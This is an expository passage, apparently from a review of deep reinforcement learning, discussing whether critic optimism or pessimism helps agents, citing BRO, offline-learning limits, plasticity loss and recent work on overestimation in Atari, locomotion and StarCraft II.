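If normalization and similar techniques can control a critic's errors, an agent may be able to use more optimism. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, an algorithm that combines a much larger critic than usual, strong regularization to keep that critic stable, and optimistic exploration. BRO outperformed the leading model-free and model-based algorithms on 40 tasks, and it was the first model-free algorithm to learn nearly optimal policies for the difficult dog and humanoid tasks.

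BRO's success does not show how much optimism contributed, because its larger critic could have raised returns by fitting the values better, even with ordinary exploration. BRO does show that training can stay stable with optimistic exploration on tasks where the 64-design study found the highest overestimation.

### Where pessimism still helps

The case against pessimism applies to agents that can test their estimates. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test them, so optimism about an unfamiliar action brings it no new information. Systems that collect data in a few large batches fall between these two cases. Che describes a result by Huang and colleagues that implies such a system must give up either pessimism or the guarantee that its policy improves with every batch.

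Che also asks why agents that collect their own data have needed pessimism, since overestimating unfamiliar actions should help them explore. Che's answer is that the inflated values make the network's parameters explode and destroy its plasticity. On this account, pessimism protects the network, and normalisation or resets could protect it too without discouraging exploration. This explanation fits the 64-design study, but it does not explain why a pessimistic algorithm did so much better than an optimistic one on Humanoid when both had the same network design.

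Research from 2025 has not settled the dispute. In Atari experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, the version of Deep Double Q-learning that overestimated least also scored lowest. They consider this consistent with earlier evidence that overestimation can help or harm. *D2 Actor Critic*, also from 2025, still needed the minimum of two critics for its best locomotion results.

Newer methods also include some pessimism. In 2026, Debes and Tuytelaars discarded the highest sampled returns before forming their targets, and QSIM raised win rates in StarCraft II by lowering the targets for teams of agents. Lowering targets may help teams more than single agents, because errors add up across agents.
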